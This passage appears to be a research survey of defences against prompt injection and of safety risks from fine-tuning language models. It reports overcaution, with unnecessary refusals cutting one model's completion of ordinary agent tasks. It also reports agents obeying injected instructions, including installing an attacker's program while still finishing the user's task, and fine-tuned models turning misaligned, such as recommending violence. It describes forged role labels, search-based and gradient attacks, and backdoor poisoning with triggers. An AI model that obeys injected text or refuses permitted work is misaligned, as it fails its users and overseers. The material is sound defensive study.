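Limited access to base models also restricts this defence. Piet and colleagues urged companies to keep offering them for fine-tuning, but OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on davinci-002 in October 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for the model and 23 October 2026 for customers' fine-tuned versions. The recommended replacement, GPT-5.4 mini, is a chat model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and even existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Developers can still download and train open base models, as Suri and McCrae did.

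There seems to be no published test of Jatmo on a 2026 base model, or against attacks that use the model's gradients to find the most effective text. It may be vulnerable to such attacks, because *StruQ* (2024), another defence that starts from a base model, stopped nearly all handwritten injections but failed against most gradient-based ones.

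## Can a general model be trained to resist injected instructions?

Jatmo protects a model by limiting it to one task. A general model that obeyed only its developer and user would not need this limit, and training has brought some models much closer to that behaviour. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained an open general model and then attacked it with up to 800 attempts per task. The attacks succeeded on 9% of tasks, down from 81% before the training. Earlier defences reported even lower rates, but against weaker attacks.

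### Ranking messages by sender

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the *instruction hierarchy* in 2024. It ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above the output of tools such as web searches. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking message when instructions conflict. The model may still follow an instruction in a web page if it fits the user's request. According to *StruQ*, OpenAI used the scheme in GPT-4o mini.

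The ranking depends on labels that show where each message came from. Some applications fill in a template and send the result as a single message, which loses those labels and gives the developer's rules and an untrusted document the same rank. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested four models this way in 16 scenarios, such as summarising documents and sorting email. One kind of injection told the model to drop its task and print a marker word, and another asked for a secret that the developer had told the model to protect. Most versions also forged the labels that chat systems use to start a new message.

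| Model | Dropped the task, raw text | Dropped the task, escaped text | Revealed the secret, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping, a precaution borrowed from web pages, replaces characters such as angle brackets with harmless codes. It breaks forged labels that contain angle brackets but leaves labels made of ordinary words intact. With GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of one angle-bracket style from 56% to 12%, while a style that uses words and colons worked every time with or without escaping. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually obeyed the injected instruction even without a forged label.

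The differences between models were much larger than the effect of escaping. Newer models weren't always more resistant, since GPT-4.1 mini was far more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o mini. Given raw text, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 336 attempts to make it drop its task, so a general model can evidently recognise at least ready-made injections without reliable labels.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

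StruQ, which slightly predates the instruction hierarchy, has two ranks, prompt and data. A small program called the front end puts reserved markers around each part and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge them. The developer fine-tunes a base model to follow only the instructions in the prompt.

The training examples come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. Half stay unchanged to preserve the model's usefulness. In the other half, any data included in an example also contains an instruction from another example, but the correct answer still responds only to the original prompt. In about half of these attacked examples, a fake answer comes before the added instruction to make it look like the next request.

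The tests tried to make the models print "Hacked!". This table compares StruQ with ordinary instruction tuning of the same base models.

| Attack | Llama 7B, ordinary | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction only | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Rewritten repeatedly by a language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
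| Optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ had little effect on usefulness. A judge model rated the StruQ version of Llama above a reference model 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the ordinary version. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

The rewritten attacks exposed a gap in the training data. StruQ's borrowed instructions are unrelated to the prompt, but 68% of the rewritten injections were closely related to it. For example, when the user asked for directions to Hollywood, the injection presented the word "hacked" as a signal of arrival. A model can learn to ignore injected instructions that are obviously off topic without learning to ignore ones that seem to be part of the user's task.

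### Learning from a good answer and a bad one

StruQ's training shows the model only the correct answer to an attacked input. SecAlign (2025) adds the answer the attacker wanted and trains the model to prefer the correct one. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign (Chen et al.), also builds its examples from Alpaca. The undefended model writes both answers, one to the user's clean request and one to the injected instruction alone, so the examples need no hand labeling.

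Let $x'$ be the attacked input, $y_w$ the correct answer and $y_l$ the attacker's answer. If $\pi$ gives the probabilities from the model in training and $\pi_0$ those from the undefended model, Meta-SecAlign minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x')}{\pi(y_l\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first logarithm measures how strongly the model now prefers the correct answer, and the second how strongly the undefended model did. Training therefore rewards improvement over the starting point, which also discourages the model from drifting so far that it loses its general abilities.

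When Chen and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of ready-made attacks fell from 98.1% to 1.8%. The model's average score on six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics was 46.9% before and 47.3% after.

### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against more determined attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In one attack, a language model proposes injections, tries them on the defended system and develops the most promising ones over hundreds of attempts. They reported success rates of 89% to 99% against four defences built around Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 100% against the model alone. The rate was 99% against Spotlighting, which marks the data so that the model can recognise it, and 89% against MELON, which also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74.2% to 57.7%.

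Meta-SecAlign did no better. The 1.8% result measured resistance to only a few familiar patterns. When Chen and colleagues reproduced the search attack, it succeeded on 89.1% of examples against their Meta-SecAlign version of Llama. They also used *PISmith* (2026), which trains a separate attacker model by reinforcement learning. With ten attempts per example, it reached a 95.1% success rate, close to the 98.7% against undefended Llama.

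### Training on stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues blame two features of Meta-SecAlign for this failure. One is the second logarithm in the formula, which uses the undefended model's behaviour under attack as the point of comparison. SecPO instead uses that model's behaviour on the clean input $x$, replacing the second logarithm with

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the undefended model favours the attacker's answer 99 to 1 when the injection is present, and the correct answer 99 to 1 when it is absent. Partway through training, the new model is evenly split between the two answers on the attacked input. Under Meta-SecAlign the bracket equals $\log 99$, or about 4.6, because an even split is much better than the undefended model's behaviour under attack. Under SecPO it equals −4.6, because an even split is much worse than the undefended model's behaviour without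 the injection. With $\beta=0.1$, SecPO therefore pushes the model towards the correct answer about 1.6 times as hard as Meta-SecAlign does. The difference is largest on examples where the injection had the greatest effect on the undefended model.

The other feature is the weakness of the training attacks. SecPO uses adversarial training, but it finds attacks by search instead of the gradient steps that work for images. For each of 19,157 examples, a language model tries 240 injections against the current version of the model being trained, and training uses the one that came closest to working. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, without generating new ones.

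The table separates the two changes. Its fourth column adds the stronger training attacks to Meta-SecAlign but keeps the old formula.

| Model and test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger training attacks | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, search, 800 attempts | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
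| Qwen, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen as an agent, search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | – | 8.8% |

Average performance on the six ordinary tests rose slightly for both models, reaching 47.5% for Llama and going from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. The protection also worked in situations outside the training data, which contained only single requests and no agent tasks. For example, injected instructions written on images succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against undefended Qwen, but none succeeded against the SecPO version in up to 1,600 attempts.

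SecPO also improved resistance to injected instructions to give a wrong answer on the assigned task. In one case, the user wanted a diagnosis and the injected text was an instruction to give a plausible but incorrect one. Across 481 cases where the injection was close to the user's task, the attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 12.3%.

These results assume that the application correctly labels all untrusted content and that the attacker can't use the model's weights. Chen and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning for training and testing. A related method trains reasoning models on the same saved injections. It cut the attack success rate on DTaP, a large set of agent tasks, from 52.4% to 15.5%.

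In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) rely less on labels. They trained four small models to list every instruction in the input and check each against the developer's system message before answering. On average, the models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, with no loss of usefulness. But the tests used seven existing attack methods, and Meta-SecAlign had also done well before attackers adapted to it.

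The usefulness scores may not reflect one drawback of SecPO. It trains a model to disregard injected content altogether, but a good review summary should pass on a customer's advice to "order one size up". Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model follow instructions in data only when the user's request authorises them.

### Commercial models

Some commercial models now resist adaptive attacks about as well as SecPO does, while others barely resist them. The first four rows below come from Chen and colleagues' own tests on 80 agent tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task. They took the figures for the two Claude models from *Render Before Reading*, which used both automated attacks and human attackers, on different tasks and with different limits on attempts.

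| Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 80.8% |

The SecPO model beat GPT-5.5 by only two tasks out of 80, too few to rank them. The much larger gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model can be highly capable and still vulnerable to injection. GPT-5.5 also completed more ordinary tasks than the SecPO model, so resisting injection hasn't required a less useful model. Newer versions have since replaced all the commercial models in the table.

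The 97.6% and the 0% in Rashidi's test are both results for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Render Before Reading* also gave the model tools and a system prompt that encouraged it to act autonomously, so the attackers' persistence may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who had seen only the 0% would have badly underestimated the risk.

Too much caution can also make a model less useful. On AgentDyn, where an agent must change its plans based on what it finds, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of 60 ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to unnecessary refusals.

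### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts ($1-0.99^{100}$). By 800 attempts, success is almost certain. The 8.8% for SecPO already covers 800 attempts, which would correspond to about one success in 8,700 independent attempts.

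Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the other 99, the average success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Differences between tasks can only lower the success rate from 63%, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise it again.

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was operating a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Ten independent attempts at 17.8% each would have given 86%, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than the average suggests. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without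 the safeguards.

Later Claude models have improved. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls it the company's most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark, but developers can't tell from a ranking how often attacks still succeed.

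### The attacks that still get through

The injections that beat SecPO often look like necessary steps in the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a programming environment. According to a project file, the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a program that fingerprints data with MD5, a weak hash function. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

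An attacker may not need to inject an instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a false bug report could lead an agent to conclude for itself that it should install the attacker's software. Training a model to ignore commands in data wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be acting on false information while doing its assigned job.

SecPO makes attacks more expensive, but they remain affordable. The average cost of a successful attack on Qwen as an agent rose from $5.92 to $34.90. Chen and colleagues have since released a cheaper version of the search that can make all 800 attempts on each of the 80 tasks for under $200 in total.

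### Hardened general models and single-task models

Neither StruQ's main tests nor SecPO's comparison of 20 models and defences includes a single-task model, so they don't show whether a single-task model or a general model trained to resist injections better withstands the same adaptive attack. StruQ cites an attack success rate of less than 1% for Jatmo's single-task models, but that figure comes from Jatmo's own tests, which used ready-made injections.

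The indirect evidence shows no clear advantage for single-task models. In Suri and McCrae's retest, at least 14 of 144 attacks succeeded against each of the three single-task models, so an attacker who kept trying would have succeeded against all three. Qwen with SecPO resisted every attack on 73 of 80 tasks, with up to 800 attempts per task. However, the retest used older models and counted a single added word as a success, whereas the attacks on Qwen had to make it misuse a tool.

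For a fair comparison, researchers would fine-tune a current base model to summarise reviews, then run the same 800-attempt search against both that model and a hardened general model, using the same reviews. The attacker's goal would have to be something both models could do by returning text, such as adding a false safety warning about a rival's product.

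## Does fine-tuning open weaknesses of its own?

Fine-tuning a model to summarise reviews changes weights it also uses for other tasks. This can weaken its safety training or alter its behaviour on unrelated questions. The fine-tuned model also depends on a base model that attackers may be able to download and a training set that they may be able to alter.

### Lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that developers can weaken a chat model's refusals by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions and answers, then sent the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of replies scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, had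 slightly smaller effects.

Alpaca teaches a model to answer almost any request, but a developer with one task would train on examples of that task. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on narrower data in *Do as I do (Safely)*, including true-or-false questions, multiple choice and maths problems. They concluded that developers who use such data in good faith are unlikely to end up with a harmful model.

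Newer models mostly follow the same pattern. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. The table covers seven models, each trained three times on each dataset with LoRA. Refusals count as weakened if the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points after fine-tuning.

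| Training data | Content | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

All three GSM8K cases came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after GSM8K training in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but in Cao and colleagues' tests Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing. Training settings may explain the disagreement. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. In Cao and colleagues' tests, repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. A developer therefore has to test the fine-tuned model, even if its training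 data was narrow and harmless.

### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to refuse.

Cao and colleagues looked for signs of forgetting in the models' activations. A chat model reads the user's request, then a few markers that signal the start of its own turn. For each original model, they trained simple classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker. They then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. Their measure of separation is

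$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where each $\mu$ is the classifier's average score for one kind of request and $s$ is the spread of the scores. In models with weakened refusals, $d'$ at the last marker fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in models that still refused. At the end of the request, it stayed at about 100% in both groups.

The fine-tuned models' activations therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests the models had not forgotten the difference. The effect of fine-tuning appeared later, just before the answer began. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and possible to recover.

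Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change at the last marker causes the weaker refusals. The distinction was also less well preserved on requests from other sources, where $d'$ at the end of the request fell to 84% in models with weakened refusals. Still, a safety monitor that reads the activations at the end of the request should keep working reasonably well after fine-tuning.

### Restoring refusals

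The simplest fix is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further.

Eiras and colleagues got better results by rewriting the safety examples in the format and style of the task data. This kept the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful instructions below 1%, even when they deliberately altered the training data to weaken refusals. Other approaches left it between 5% and 84%.

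*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals last longer when the original safety data is less similar to the later task data. This seems to conflict with the finding of Eiras and colleagues, but they train on safety and task data together, whereas the 2025 paper studies earlier safety training that the task data may overwrite.

Developers can also try to repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal direction associated with refusals from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, generally restored the most safety but made the models less useful. Some other repair methods made models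 with strong safeguards less safe.

### Misbehaviour far outside the task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. Models trained on secure code didn't show this effect, now known as emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

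Most developers have no reason to train on harmful answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and misbehaviour hardly increased. The risk is greater for developers whose data contains bad examples, such as code copied from poorly secured projects, or fake reviews that a shop wants a model to imitate to test the shop's filters.

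Even fine-tuning on insecure code does not consistently cause misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared in both training runs only for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. The models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the task skill. OpenAI's service didn't let them stop early with GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

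Misalignment was harder to prevent when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice than when they were fine-tuned on code. It appeared in all 12 models tested, and early stopping couldn't prevent it without losing more than 10% of the task skill. However, many of the test questions were about harm and safety, so they were closer to the training data than they had been for code.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets, measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, the shift is

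$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The second study included no model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a stronger effect in very large models. But Ministral's result suggests that smaller models aren't reliably safe, even if some of its shift reflects a loss of ability. Qwen's shift may have been near zero because LoRA left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched.

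The form of the training data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. They also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training on advice caused more misalignment than training on code, and changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Given these findings, it is risky to predict what one dataset will do from results on another.

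### Attacks built on the parent

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the parent model's internal processing in place. Suppose a public image model turns an input $x$ into features $f(x)$, and a developer adds a final layer with weights $w$ for a private task. If fine-tuning barely changes $f$, then an altered input changes the new model's score by about

$$w\cdot\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big).$$

The attacker doesn't know $w$, but can use the public parent to find a small $\delta$ that moves the features a long way, which will often change the final answer too. *Headless Horseman* (2020) noted that such attacks need no knowledge of the private dataset or even its labels.

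*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that vision models for several tasks, including image captioning and answering questions about pictures, inherited weaknesses from their parent. Hiding the parent's identity may not help much, because attacks built on a different public model were sometimes stronger. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) reports that training only a few weights typically leaves a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. This fits the explanation that the weaknesses come from features kept from the parent, although training fewer weights doesn't always preserve more of those features.

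Fine-tuned text classifiers also inherit weaknesses from their parent models. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) studied models that developers had shared on the site Hugging Face. On average, 78.57% of the inputs that fooled a parent also fooled its fine-tuned descendant, though some of those inputs would probably fool unrelated classifiers too.

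*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public chat models. A standard attack built on the parent model worked on 9% to 40% of harmful requests, depending on the parent, compared with 30% to 70% when it was built directly on the fine-tuned versions. The paper's own transfer attack reached 63% to 89% without access to the fine-tuned models.

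Inheritance may not explain all of this success, because four of the five training datasets contained the kind of instructions that weaken refusals, which may have made some fine-tuned models easier to jailbreak by any method. But weaker refusals alone don't easily explain why attacks built on a model's own parent transferred much better than attacks built on unrelated models.

These weaknesses do not give a developer who has chosen a public model a reason to use it zero-shot instead of fine-tuning it, because an attacker could then download the exact model in use, as with undefended CLIP. Inherited weaknesses matter more when the developer could instead use a private model or train one from scratch. They also mean that an attacker can use a public generalist model to prepare attacks on specialised systems, as with TabPFN.

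### Fine-tuning more than once

The parent model may itself be fine-tuned. For example, a developer building a gender-bias detector might start from a hate-speech detector, hoping that some of what that model learned carries over.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on ten models, including four from the BERT family. They trained each model on 600 examples of the target task, either directly or after training it on 12,000 examples of a related task. The attacks replaced words with close synonyms. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, first without the earlier training, then with it.

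| Model | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.6% → 55.8% | 47.0% → 51.6% | 49.0% → 51.5% |
| BERT-large | 48.5% → 51.3% | 50.0% → 49.5% | 49.1% → 51.6% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% → 55.7% | 34.8% → 44.5% | 43.1% → 46.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.3% → 46.3% | 35.5% → 47.4% | 36.0% → 40.3% |

Attack success rose in ten of these 12 cases and fell in two. Across all ten models, it rose in 25 of 30 cases. Ordinary accuracy predicted these changes poorly. For example, BERT's accuracy on gender bias rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, while attacks on the model succeeded much more often.

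Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with the extra training. That is true on average within the BERT family, but RoBERTa-large had the biggest relative increase of all, on political bias. The causes are uncertain, but the earlier task may teach the model to rely on particular words, which synonym attacks then replace.

In a separate experiment, they trained BERT on all three tasks in turn, with attacked examples making up 10% of the data. The final attack success rate was lower than after the same sequence on ordinary data for gender bias (26.4% versus 33.1%) and political bias (28.2% versus 29.7%), but higher for hate speech (25.3% versus 21.6%).

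### Poisoned task data

A developer who fine-tunes a model also has to trust the training examples. If the shop trains a sentiment classifier on customer reviews, with star ratings as labels, anyone who posts a review can supply both an input and its label.

One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the input. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

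As a hypothetical example, if 50 poisoned reviews are enough in a training set of 1,000, about 50 may also be enough in a set of 100,000, where they make up only 0.05%. Collecting more reviews then gives little protection and makes each poisoned one harder to find. Ordinary tests may also miss the problem, because the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

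Small datasets, like the one behind Piet and colleagues' review summariser, have an advantage here, since someone can read every example.

### When the model only returns a label

If the software around the sentiment classifier accepts only "positive" or "negative", it hardly matters whether fine-tuning has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because any dangerous instructions it wrote would not reach the user. Most of the behaviour that researchers call emergent misalignment would be blocked too.

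An output format gives less protection when the model has only learned it. Hewitt and colleagues' single-task models still answered many unrelated requests, so a chat model fine-tuned to write one-word labels might write something else when the input is unusual.

Refusal training does matter when the label is itself a safety judgement. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Alpaca examples to fine-tune three guard models, which screen requests for other systems. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards. It didn't comply with the prompts, but it no longer gave a clear verdict, so a system that blocks only flagged requests would have let them all through. Adding a penalty during training to preserve the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts brought refusals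 back to 75%.

The test used only 20 harmful prompts, and Alpaca is an odd choice for fine-tuning a guard model because its examples are free-form answers. Training on new labelled requests might do much less damage.

Emergent misalignment could also affect labels in subtler ways. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but they shifted towards discrimination by an average of 0.18. A résumé screener could discriminate through yes-or-no answers alone, although Domingues and colleagues didn't test such models.

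Restricting the output doesn't protect against inherited evasion attacks or poisoned training data, since the attacker may only want a wrong label. Using the same public parent model zero-shot wouldn't prevent the evasion attacks either. There would be no task training set to poison through customer reviews, but the parent's own training data could still contain planted material.

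## Can a general model be confined to one task?

A shop that uses a general chat model to summarize reviews can make it refuse every other request, which is called scoping. Jatmo is meant to produce a model that can do only one task, whereas a scoped model can usually still do other tasks but declines them. Scoping works well against the kinds of off-topic requests the developer planned for, but less reliably against unfamiliar or disguised ones.

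### Five ways to scope a model

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods for confining a model to certain tasks. The simplest is a system prompt that names the allowed tasks and tells the model to answer "I cannot answer that" to anything else. This adds text to the model's input without changing its weights, so text from the user can work against it.

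Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on correct answers to allowed requests and a fixed refusal for off-topic ones. Preference training, the approach behind Meta-SecAlign, trains the model to favor the refusal for off-topic requests and the real answer for allowed ones.

A probe is a small separate network that reads the model's activations and decides whether to accept the request. Yunis and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. They average the activations over the whole request at each layer, scale each average to length 1, and give the probe the scaled averages from all layers together.

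Circuit breakers disrupt the model's processing of unwanted requests. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) invented them to block harmful answers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and Yunis and colleagues adapted them to off-topic requests. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's activations at certain layers for a request $x$, and $h(x)$ those of the model in training. For an off-topic request $x_r$ and an allowed request $x_a$, training minimises

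$$b_t\,\max\{0,\;\cos(h_0(x_r),\,h(x_r))\}\;+\;a_t\,\lVert h_0(x_a)-h(x_a)\rVert^2.$$

The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the activations for off-topic requests away from their old direction, and the maximum stops the push once they reach a right angle. The second term penalises any change on allowed requests. In Zou and colleagues' version, the weight $b_t$ falls by half during training while $a_t$ rises from zero to the same level, so training starts by disrupting off-topic requests and gradually adds protection for allowed ones. The finished model often responds to an off-topic request by repeating a single token.

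### How often each method refuses

Yunis and colleagues used three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families. Most of the requests came from a public collection of language tasks. When sentiment analysis was the only allowed task, the system prompt was not enough to confine the models to it, and the other methods worked better on some models than on others.

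In a harder test, Mistral 7B had six allowed tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic language, summarisation, text completion, story writing and dialogue. The refusal examples came from maths word problems and "program execution" (working out the result of a described function). Question answering and Alpaca's general requests were also off-topic but were absent from the refusal examples. In a second test, the two groups were swapped, so the model was trained to accept maths and program execution and refuse the original six tasks.

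All methods included the system prompt. The table shows the share of requests refused. The task score measures the quality of answers to allowed requests, and 1 is the best score.

| Method | Task score, six tasks allowed | Allowed requests refused | Familiar off-topic refused | Unfamiliar off-topic refused | Unfamiliar off-topic refused, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
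| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Probe | – | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With six tasks allowed, the model given supervised fine-tuning refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the model without it, even though both used the same system prompt. The ranges around the two figures overlap, so the difference may not be real, but fine-tuning didn't help with these requests.

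The probe caught more unfamiliar off-topic requests than the other methods did, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Suppose a shop's assistant receives 950 allowed requests and 50 unfamiliar off-topic ones. At these rates, the probe would let through about 5 of the 50 and wrongly refuse about 180 of the 950. Supervised fine-tuning would let through 36 and wrongly refuse about 10. If an off-topic answer does the shop almost no harm, the fine-tuned model may well be the better choice.

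### Why varied refusal examples matter

A model trained to refuse only maths and program execution could learn to refuse everything outside the six allowed tasks, or to answer everything that doesn't look like maths or a function. Both rules fit all the training examples, but only the first would make the model refuse unfamiliar requests outside those tasks.

In the second test, the refusal examples covered six tasks instead of two, and the model refused more of the unfamiliar requests with every trained method. With the system prompt alone, it refused fewer than before, so the requests hadn't simply become easier to refuse. But the allowed tasks also changed, so the increase may not be due only to the greater variety of refusal examples.

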